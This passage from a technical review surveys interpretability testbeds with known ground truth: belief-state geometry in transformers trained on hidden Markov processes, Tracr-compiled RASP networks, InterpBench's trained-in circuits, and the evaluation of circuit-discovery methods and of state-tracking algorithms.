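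Some points have the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens. After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the next two tokens after "1, 0" can be 01, 10 or 11, while after "0, 1" they can only be 00 or 10. A network that stored only its next-token prediction would not need to distinguish these cases.

This testbed is the closest so far to a weather test with an exact solution. The formula gives the correct probabilities for every sequence of tokens and for any belief a researcher writes into the network, even one that no sequence leads to. For example, changing the belief from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) should lower the probability of a 0 from 0.5 to exactly 0.25. Othello with random moves also has exact probabilities, but its rules don't predict how a network will arrange different boards in its activations.

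However, the formula describes an ideal predictor, and a trained network may make similar predictions in another way. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts one of their test processes perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. Researchers therefore have to test whether trained networks have the predicted geometry.

### Finding the geometry by regression

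Shai and colleagues tested it on a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. Each state emits one token most often but can emit the others, so the observer never becomes certain of the state. The possible beliefs form a fractal because each token maps the whole set of beliefs into one part of the triangle, and repeated tokens produce smaller copies of the set within those copies.

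They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from this process, used the formula to label each activation vector with the correct belief, and fitted a linear regression from the vector's 64 entries to the three probabilities. The regression's outputs closely matched the predicted fractal, including on sequences left out of the fit. When they shuffled the labels, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

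Mess3 has a weakness as a test because each belief corresponds to a different set of next-token probabilities, and a linear map converts one into the other. Any network that predicts the next token well might therefore show the same fractal. Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between beliefs in the network's representation closely followed the correct distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This is good evidence that the network stores more than its next prediction. However, the geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers, so an edit to a single layer could not replace the whole belief.

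A successful regression doesn't always show that the network learned anything. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state processes and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the beliefs decoded from their activations and the correct beliefs. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. When the tokens gave clear evidence of the state, the average divergence was 0.029 for trained transformers and 0.032 for untrained ones. A regression on just the last four tokens, with no network, did slightly better at 0.027. A few recent tokens were evidently enough to estimate the belief, and even a network with random weights preserves information about them.

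In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) predicted in more detail how a transformer computes beliefs. Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, but an attention head adds up contributions from many tokens at once. They derived an approximation in which each token adjusts the belief independently of the others. For Mess3, it predicts that a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a token four steps further back has about 9 per cent as much influence.

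The attention weights of a trained one-layer transformer followed this pattern. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal different from the belief geometry, and the feed-forward network then turned it into the belief geometry. This is stronger evidence than a fit to the final beliefs alone, because the theory predicted an intermediate step that the researchers had not put into the training data.

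### Testing the geometry by intervention

Shai and colleagues' evidence came from regression, and they acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the network uses the beliefs for Bayesian updating. Several researchers have since tried editing the beliefs. The edits often change the next-token prediction as the theory predicts, but success depends on how researchers find the directions to edit.

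In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) edited the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. This version of Mess3 stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and emits that state's most likely token with probability 0.85. If an edit sets the belief to certainty in one state, the correct next-token probabilities are 77.25, 11.375 and 11.375 per cent. The researchers moved the belief towards 496 points spread evenly over the triangle and calculated the error against the exact probabilities.

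| Method for finding the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in the prediction after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but edits along its directions barely changed the output. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, recovered the belief about 40 times less accurately but reduced the error after an edit by a factor of about 110. The ridge directions were also much closer to those found by distributed alignment search, which chooses directions by the effect of edits.

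Emneby and colleagues explain the difference by the weight that a regression gives to each independent direction in the activations. Ordinary regression divides the direction's covariance with the belief by the direction's variance, so a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, while another has a covariance of 0.00001 and a variance of 0.000001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10. If ridge regression adds 0.01 to each variance, the weights become 0.495 and 0.001. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight, and changing the activations along it had almost no effect on the output.

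This shows that directions the network doesn't use can give an accurate picture of the predicted geometry, and that other directions in the same network affect the output roughly as the theory predicts. But Emneby and colleagues made their edits at the end of the network, where little computation remains beyond turning the activations into token probabilities. Since beliefs and next-token probabilities are equivalent in Mess3, the edits could have worked by changing a stored prediction instead of a stored belief.

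In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from two interacting processes, each of which receives the other's output as its input. In theory, an ideal predictor can keep a separate belief about each process, which takes fewer numbers than one belief about every combination of their states. If one process has three states and the other has nine, separate beliefs take 2 + 8 = 10 numbers instead of 26. The trained transformers stored the two beliefs in separate parts of their activations. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one belief with the belief from another sequence and compared the network's output with the exact probabilities for the new combination. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original output and those probabilities. Mixing the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the network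 uses beliefs as continuous quantities. Edits did not work well for every process tested.

Abdullah X tested a simpler edit, replacing the activations at one position with the average for a particular hidden state. The target was the exact probabilities for a process known to be in that state. When the tokens gave clear evidence of the state, inserting the correct average lowered the KL divergence from the target from 0.785 to 0.323, while inserting the average for the wrong state raised it to 0.938. When the tokens were ambiguous, the correct and wrong averages gave nearly the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228.

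The network may still follow the theory despite the remaining error of 0.323. The target assumes certainty about the state, but even with clear tokens, an ideal observer's best guess is correct only 56 per cent of the time, so an average of ordinary activations represents an uncertain belief.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, applied the same ideas to six general-purpose language models. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes and found that linear probes could read the beliefs from the activations. When they edited the beliefs at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards the exact probabilities for the new beliefs. Edits in the last third of the layers worked best, and sometimes brought the predictions as close to the new probabilities as the unedited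 predictions had been to the original ones.

Balcells and colleagues also tried to separate beliefs from next-token predictions. They edited activations along directions that change the belief but leave the correct next-token probabilities unchanged, and probes in later layers detected the change. They did not establish whether these edits affect the model's predictions for later tokens.

The "0, 1, random" process could be used to test this. After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so replacing one belief with the other should not change the immediate prediction. If the next token is 0, however, the predictions should then differ, because "1, 0, 0" must be followed by 1 and "0, 1, 0" by 0. If replacing the belief after "1, 0" with the one after "0, 1" made the network predict 0 after "1, 0, 0", this would be strong evidence that the network stores a belief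 and carries it forward.

A failure would be harder to interpret. The formula calculates each new belief from the previous one, but a transformer can recalculate the belief at every position from all the earlier tokens. The attention heads that Piotrowski and colleagues studied combine contributions from earlier tokens in this way. A network could therefore use an edited belief for the immediate prediction but not to calculate its belief one token later.

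## Transformers with a compiled or planted circuit

A formula gives the best possible prediction for a hidden Markov process, but a transformer can compute that prediction by a different method. To know the method as well, researchers have to put the algorithm into the network themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this. A compiler can write the weights directly from a program, or researchers can train a network by gradient descent and penalise it when its internal steps differ from those of a chosen algorithm.

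### A program in the form of a transformer

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each RASP variable is a list with one value for each input position. For the input "hello", the built-in variable *tokens* holds h, e, l, l, o, and *indices* holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

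Elementwise operations apply the same function at every position, as a feed-forward layer does. For example, multiplying *indices* by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. A program moves information between positions, as an attention head does, by using *select* and *aggregate*. *Select* sets which positions each position reads from, and *aggregate* averages a variable over them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the values 10, 20 and 30. If the first position selects only itself, the second selects nothing and the third selects the first two, the result is 10, 0, 15.

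Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. The table shows the program running on the string "x a c x". Its last two rows show what happens if a researcher changes the third mark from 0 to 1 before the last line runs.

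| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| is_x after the edit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| frac_prevs after the edit | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

No string with "c" as its third token produces the edited marks, but the program still gives an exact answer for them. If a network follows this program, the same edit to its activations must produce the same four fractions. The program also specifies every intermediate value, whereas the rules of Othello give the correct moves for an edited board without specifying how the network should compute them.

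### From program to weights

Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. It first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates the operations separately, turning each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block and each *select*, together with its *aggregate*, into an attention head. Finally, it arranges the blocks in layers so that each block comes after those whose results it needs.

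Tracr gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables. It reserves these directions through the whole network, even in layers that don't use the variable. It stores a number, such as the value of is_x, as a length along a single direction. For a variable with separate categories, such as the token, it reserves one direction per category and puts a 1 in the direction that applies. The compiled fraction program's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

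The first attention layer of this network does nothing, because the program starts with an elementwise operation. The first feed-forward layer reads the token and writes `is_x`. The second attention layer calculates `frac_prevs`, and the last feed-forward layer does nothing.

An attention head normally spreads its attention unevenly over many positions, so Tracr has to force it to take a plain average. It gives every selected position a score of 100 and every other position a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the selected positions share the weight equally and the others get practically none. At the third position of "x a c x", the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Multiplying them by the marks 1, 0, 0 and 1 and summing gives 1/3. The weights must add up to 1 even when a position selects nothing, so Tracr adds a marker at the beginning of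 the input to receive the weight in that case. The marker's score is 50, which matters only when no other position scores 100.

The compiler's record can also distinguish networks that behave identically. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two compiled programs that give the same output at every position (98 in total) in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters, each a or b. It scores candidate pairs of features for selected components of the networks. For each task, the compiler's pair scored best, and none of 500 random pairs matched it. But at the components that write the final output, 500 random pairs of another type all scored as well as the compiler's pair, so the test could not identify the true features there.

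### Why compiled weights are unnatural

Gradient descent would be very unlikely to produce a compiled network. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of its weights and activations are zero and that none of its features overlap. Its variables also lie along the coordinate axes of the residual stream, so a researcher can read is_x from a single number without any interpretability method. A method that only works when features line up with the axes would do well on compiled networks and fail on most others. To prevent this, Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes or compressing the network.

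To compress a network, they insert a matrix W that maps its D-dimensional residual stream to a smaller one with d dimensions. Each layer writes to the smaller stream through W and reads from it through the transpose of W. They freeze all other weights and train W to minimise

L = L_out + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)².

L_out is the error in the final output, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original network, and ĥᵢ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term is meant to preserve the original computation, since the compressed network could otherwise learn a different way to produce the right answers.

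The fraction program's residual stream could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. With 8 dimensions, the three features the task needs ("x", is_x and frac_prevs) mostly had their own dimensions. The compressed network dropped the directions for the tokens a, b and c, which the program treats alike. It stored positions along overlapping directions, so it had some of the superposition that compiled networks lack.

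However, compression can change the algorithm. Lindner and colleagues compressed a program that sorts numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each one, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. The compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original network's stayed at about 0.8. The original network uses a separate direction for each place, while the compressed one seems to store the place as a number along a single direction. A researcher who used the compiler's labels to edit an item's place would be editing a representation the network no longer uses, and could wrongly blame the editing method when the edit failed.

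Compression also leaves much of the unnatural structure in place. Gupta and colleagues note that a component whose weights were all zero before compression still has all-zero weights afterwards.

RASP limits what a compiled network can do. In a RASP program, attention either selects a position or doesn't, and the program returns definite values, whereas language models return probabilities and many of their components only raise or lower the probability of certain tokens. Some trained networks may still compute something close to a RASP program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was sufficient for the task. This often produced simple programs when the transformer had learned to handle inputs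 longer than those in its training data. The finding supports RASP as a description of small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, not of language models in general.

Writing RASP programs is slow, which limited the number of compiled networks available for tests. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) therefore assembled *TracrBench*, a set of 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. They asked GPT-4 to write all the programs, kept the 49 that were correct, and wrote the rest by hand. They compared each program's RASP code and compiled transformer with a Python function on 1,000 inputs. Most programs have 3 to 10 RASP operations, and the longest has 43.

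Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. They argue that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, but that the reverse need not hold. Lindner and colleagues likewise call such tests a minimum bar, but they add that some methods might depend on properties that real models have and compiled models lack. Such a method could fail on a compiled model and still be useful.

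### Training a network to follow the program

Planting a circuit is an attempt to keep the known algorithm while letting gradient descent choose the weights. Geiger and colleagues introduced the basic method, interchange intervention training, in 2022. The researcher first chooses an algorithm and assigns each of its variables to one or more components of an untrained network. During training, the researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and penalises any difference between their outputs:

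L_IIT = Σ Loss( H(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)) ).

Here b is the base input and s is the source input. H(b, s, V) is the algorithm's output for b when variable V takes the value it has for s. Π(V) is the set of network components assigned to V, and N(b, s, Π(V)) is the network's output for b when those components take the activations they have for s. The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and Loss measures the difference between the two outputs. A second term, the behaviour loss, penalises wrong answers when no activations are swapped.

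These two terms leave the rest of the network unconstrained. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose that the algorithm first computes V = 3x and then adds 2, and that the network adds up its three nodes:

A = 3x, B = x, C = 2 − x.

A is the node assigned to V. For x = 1, the network correctly returns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. If we replace A with its value for x = 4, the network returns 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, matching the algorithm's 12 + 2 = 14 after the same swap. Both losses are therefore zero. But if we instead replace B with its value for x = 4, the network returns 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. B affects the output although it is supposedly outside the circuit, and training never penalised this because it never intervened on B.

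Gupta and colleagues solve this with strict interchange intervention training, which adds a strictness loss:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, N(b, s, U) ).

U is a component that the researcher has not assigned to any variable, and y_b is the correct output for the base input. Swapping U should leave the answer unchanged. In the example, the swap of B gives 8 where the correct output is 5, so with a squared-error loss the penalty is 9. Training could remove the penalty by changing the nodes to

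A = 3x, B = 2, C = 0.

Swapping B or C now has no effect. But B still supplies the constant 2, so setting B to zero would lower every answer by 2. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their loss allows components outside the circuit to make constant contributions like this.

### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a compiled Tracr network. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The tasks include detecting spam from keywords, removing repeated tokens and calculating the fraction of tokens that are "x". The remaining transformer identifies indirect objects, for example by completing "Anna and Ben had a book, and Ben gave it to" with "Anna". Its algorithm is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small, an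 early language model.

The networks derived from Tracr have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with one or two in most of the compiled originals, so some heads can lie outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of these networks in detail, along with the indirect-object network. They trained the 16 until every swap of a component, inside or outside the circuit, gave the intended result on the validation data.

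The first check was to swap one component at a time and count how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 networks, swapping any component in the circuit changed the output every time. Swapping components outside the circuit almost never had an effect, and the largest effect was 9 per cent. In networks trained without the strictness loss, swapping outside components often had large effects, as expected from the 3x + 2 example.

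The same check shows why a circuit found in a trained network is a poor substitute for a planted one. Gupta and colleagues applied it to the published indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed the output 2.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for components outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first feed-forward layer, which the original researchers had not studied. Swapping that layer changed the output 99.9 per cent of the time. In the planted version, no component outside the circuit had an effect above 0.1 per cent.

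Because training used swaps, a network could pass the swap test without having the right circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced each component's activations with their average over the data, and then with zeros. They also tested replacing all the components outside the circuit at once. The table gives some of the results. For numerical tasks, an answer counts as changed if it moves by 0.05 or more.

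| Task | Largest effect of one outside component: swap | Average | Zero | Accuracy with all outside components averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens that are "x" | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Copy the input | 1% | 1% | 0% | 63.2% |
| Keep only unique tokens | 4% | 4% | 11% | 88.9% |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

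Replacing one component's output at a time with its average confirmed the planted circuits, but zeroing did not. In 8 of the 16 networks, zeroing at least one component outside the circuit changed the output. Gupta and colleagues write that this "may indicate that InterpBench circuits are not entirely true", though they also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A fairly harmless explanation is that the outside components contribute constants, as B does in the 3x + 2 example. If B always equals 2, its average is also 2, so only zeroing has an effect. Most of the outside components that had large effects when zeroed varied little between inputs, which supports this explanation. The researchers leave the few exceptions unexplained.

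The last column is harder to explain this way. If every outside component contributed only a constant, replacing them all with their averages would change nothing, but doing so made a network that only copies its input lose more than a third of its accuracy. During strict training, only one outside component was changed at a time, so the training could miss effects that appear only when several change together. Gupta and colleagues point out that editing many components at once can push activations outside their normal range, which also happens in naturally trained networks. That may explain why the loss was so large, but replacing activations with their averages changes them only if they vary.

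The zero accuracy on the fraction task is partly due to the strict tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy was 84.1 per cent. But the correct answers all lie between 0 and 1, so that tolerance is a quarter of the range.

### How natural the planted networks are

To test whether planted networks resemble ordinary ones, Gupta and colleagues also trained natural networks, which have no planted circuit, on the same tasks. For the fraction task, the KL divergence between the weight distributions of the natural and compiled networks was 6.87, while between the natural and planted networks it was 0.16. This comparison can rule out the most obvious oddities of compiled weights, such as the excess of zeros. It is weak evidence that planted networks have a natural structure, because randomly shuffling a network's weights would destroy what the network had learned without changing the weight distribution.

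The researchers also compared how the networks respond to Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a method for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output through the network's graph, intervening on each connection and removing it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. For a range of thresholds, the researchers replaced the outputs of the components that ACDC had rejected with their averages, then measured the network's accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation with the natural networks' accuracy was 0.80 for planted networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. This evidence is more relevant than the weight distributions because the benchmark is meant to test methods like ACDC.

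Networks trained without the strictness loss were slightly closer to natural networks on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a firm claim. Still, one would expect the strictness loss to make networks somewhat less realistic, because ordinary training does not force most of a network to be irrelevant to its task.

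### Ranking circuit-discovery methods

Because the true circuits were known, Gupta and colleagues could grade five discovery methods. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps or removes each component, and a variant masks connections instead. Edge Attribution Patching estimates the effect of each connection from a gradient, the rate at which the output error changes when an activation changes slightly. A variant with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between two activations.

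Each method's score is the area under a curve that plots true connections found against false ones included, as the method becomes less selective. This area equals the probability that the method ranks a random true connection above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The next table compares ACDC's scores on the 16 networks with the other methods' scores. Its last column gives the probability that a random ACDC score is higher than a random score from the other method, with ties counting as half.

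| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Edge Attribution Patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork Probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork Probing on connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Edge Attribution Patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC was clearly better than the first two methods. Its advantage over Subnetwork Probing on connections is doubtful, although Gupta and colleagues count it as significant because the p-value of 0.028 is below 0.05. The probability of 0.541 is close to an even chance, and that p-value is not very convincing after ten pairwise comparisons between methods. It is safer to say that three methods did about equally well.

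An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing on components. Gupta and colleagues take their clearer result as a sign that the benchmark is useful. But the scoring may explain part of the difference. Subnetwork Probing on components doesn't choose connections, so the researchers counted a connection as found whenever the method kept the components at both ends. The method therefore can't reject a false connection between two components that belong to the circuit. The variant that can reject such connections performed nearly as well as ACDC.

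The poor result for ordinary Edge Attribution Patching may have more to do with the planted networks than with the method. Gupta and colleagues inspected the gradients and found that they were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. The following example shows why this matters. Suppose that the output depends on an activation a as

f(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(a − 0.5))).

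Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1. But the curve is nearly flat at a = 0, with a gradient of about 0.0009, so multiplying this gradient by the change in a predicts an effect of only 0.0009. Using the average gradient at ten evenly spaced points between 0.05 and 0.95 instead predicts 0.998, which is almost exactly right. ACDC avoids the problem by making the change and measuring the result.

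This fits the large difference between the two versions of Edge Attribution Patching. It doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Subnetwork Probing also relies on gradients and its variant for connections did well. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such small networks will not give faithful results on large language models. That argument is weaker if strict training flattened the gradients. A method that fails for that reason might still work on a network with ordinary gradients, so the ranking needs to be tested on larger models.

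The circuits are also very simple. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, examined 84 of them and counted 163 components, fewer than two per circuit on average. Only 43 of the components are attention heads, so at least 41 of the circuits have none and can only process each position separately. Many TracrBench tasks are of this type, such as taking the square root of every number in a list, which a single feed-forward layer can do by looking up the answer. Such a network contains little for circuit-finding methods to find.

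### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network performs one task, while a language model performs many and reuses components across several of them. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended strict training to networks with several planted circuits. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and make language models hard to interpret.

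They began with four tasks. Two are to check whether every parenthesis so far in a string has a partner, and whether there are more opening than closing parentheses. The other two are to remove immediate repetitions from a string of letters, and to remove every letter that has appeared before. For each task, they designed an algorithm by hand and checked that they could plant it in its own network. They then combined tasks in a single network, where a number at the start of the input indicates the task. The circuits share feed-forward layers but use different attention heads, and one more head reads the task number.

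Swaps between tasks caused a new difficulty, because some of them have no correct answer. If the base input is a string of letters and a swap brings in the task number for parentheses, the algorithm has to judge whether a string of letters is balanced. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had to invent a convention to give the algorithm an output to compute, and they chose to replace the invalid letters with random parentheses. So when circuits share a network, even a completely known algorithm may not determine the right answer to every intervention.

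They also changed the training method. They suspected that two outside components could each act as a backup for the other, so swapping either alone would have no effect. To prevent this, they swapped a random selection of the outside components at each step, including each with a probability of one half. They also summed the three losses and updated the weights once per batch, instead of separately for each loss, as in the original method. Gupta and colleagues adopted these changes for the 69 Tracr-derived InterpBench networks that were not among the 16 in their main evaluation. Swapping random selections addresses the type of joint effect that the averaging test revealed in the original 16.

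Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not have time to check whether any neurons were polysemantic or to train sparse autoencoders on the networks. They point out that if an autoencoder fails to find the variables of the planted algorithm, this could mean either that the autoencoder is bad or that the training did not plant the algorithm as intended. Compiled networks avoid this ambiguity because the compiler determines where every variable is, but they have no superposition for an autoencoder to undo.

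They reviewed the original InterpBench tasks and found that some did not work as intended and others were "pure memorization". They considered five tasks the most robust, including both tasks about fractions. The networks did worst on these two tasks when Gupta and colleagues averaged out all the components outside the circuit. A researcher who wants a demanding task and a secure circuit therefore has few networks to choose from.

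### From finding circuits to explaining them

Circuit-discovery methods identify which components matter, but not what they do. Khan and colleagues turned InterpBench into a test of explanation by tracing each component back to the line of RASP it implements. They gave every component a short description and one of five labels. In the fraction network, for example, the feed-forward layer that marks each "x" is an "indicator", and the attention head that averages the marks is an "aggregator".

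They then gave language models the circuit, example inputs and outputs, and tools for running interventions. For each component, the model proposed a hypothesis, designed an intervention to test it, and revised the hypothesis if the test failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four models under test, also graded all the descriptions. The researchers kept the lower of the two grades, partly to limit the effect of a model favouring its own work.

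| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct component labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

The quality of the component descriptions is probably the most informative result, because describing a component correctly requires some idea of the intermediate step. Even the best model scored only 0.59. A model that labelled every component a "mapper", the most common label, would be right 44 per cent of the time, and it might guess the whole task from the examples without examining the network. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually started from reasonable hypotheses and went wrong later, through incomplete tests or code that failed to run.

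Other researchers have tried to bring known structure closer to real language. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a compiled algorithm into an existing language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains models on ordinary text but lets only a fixed number of neurons in each feed-forward layer be active at a time, so the layer's output is a sum of a few vectors that researchers can identify exactly. When the experimenters trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. The sparse neurons therefore provide a known set of units to look for in a model that has learned from natural language. But training still determined what the model does with those units, so a researcher who switches one off knows exactly what changed inside the network but has no program to compute what the output should be.

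## When an edit gives the right answer for the wrong reason

If researchers edit a network's activations and its output then matches the known answer, the match alone doesn't establish that the network computes the answer in the way they supposed. A different algorithm may give the same output after the same edit. The edit may work through a normally idle part of the network, or the procedure that found the edit may have supplied the answer itself. A network can also predict the next token correctly even if its longer predictions don't fit any consistent world.

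### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task in which the known state is the order of three or five objects. The model reads a list of rearrangements and has to output the current order after each one. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on lists of 100 rearrangements, then investigated how the models tracked the order.

Three objects start in the order ABC and go through four moves: swap the first two objects, swap the last two, swap the first two again, and move the first object to the end. The order becomes BAC, then BCA, then CBA, and finally BAC.

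A network could instead combine neighbouring moves. The first two moves together send the first object to the end, and the last two moves together swap the last two objects. Applying these two combined moves to ABC gives BCA and then BAC, as before. Li, Guo and Andreas call this the associative algorithm. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so 100 moves need about 7 layers instead of 100.

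Their parity-associative algorithm first determines whether the moves amount to an odd or even number of swaps. Sending the first object to the end takes two swaps, so the four moves amount to five swaps, which is odd. Only BAC, ACB and CBA are an odd number of swaps away from ABC. The network then has to choose among these three, for example by working out which object comes last. If that is C, the answer is BAC.

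Both algorithms always give the right answer, so testing the final answer cannot tell them apart, but editing the network's activations halfway through can. To do this, we change the first move so that it also sends the first object to the end. This makes the final order BCA, which is an even number of swaps from ABC. We then run the network on the altered list but, after the layer that combines neighbouring moves, restore the activations at the first two positions to their values from the original list.

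If the model uses the associative algorithm, the last position has yet to receive the combined effect of the first two moves. It receives the original version, so the model outputs BAC. If the model uses the parity-associative algorithm, the last position already encodes that the altered list has an even number of swaps. The restored activations indicate that C comes last, and ABC is the only order ending in C that an even number of swaps can produce, so the model outputs ABC.

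| Algorithm | Original list | Altered list | Altered list, activations restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | BAC | BCA | BAC |
| Parity-associative | BAC | BCA | ABC |

Li, Guo and Andreas found both patterns in trained models, sometimes in models that differed only in the order of their training data. In some models, restoring activations in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as in the last row. Probes could decode parity from the early layers of these models, but only from the last layer of the others, or not at all. In one parity-type model for three objects, an attention head attended significantly more to odd rearrangements at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the corresponding associative model did so at more than 3 per cent of lengths.

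The difference affects how the models behave on longer lists. Models of the associative type generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. Models of the other type still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. A researcher who tested only lists of the training length would have missed this.

The researchers found no evidence that any model applied the moves one at a time. They caution that either of the other two algorithms would produce these patterns, but that the patterns don't establish that a model uses one of them, because the real mechanism is probably more complicated. The evidence against the one-at-a-time algorithm is therefore stronger than the evidence for either of the other two.

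### Many explanations for one small network

Li, Guo and Andreas compared a handful of algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies a network small enough to test every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of the possible circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The paper then lists every consistent way to read each circuit's units as logic gates, with an average of 536 readings per circuit and about 45,500 in total.

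They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places to put their variables. For example, one way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first". They found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including at least one for each algorithm, so even a perfect score did not determine which algorithm the network used.

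These totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four possible pairs of inputs, so a test can rule out few explanations. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though not significantly beyond four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. A much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

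Planting a circuit with the strictness loss removes some of this freedom, but ordinary training has no such constraint.

### Edits that open an idle pathway

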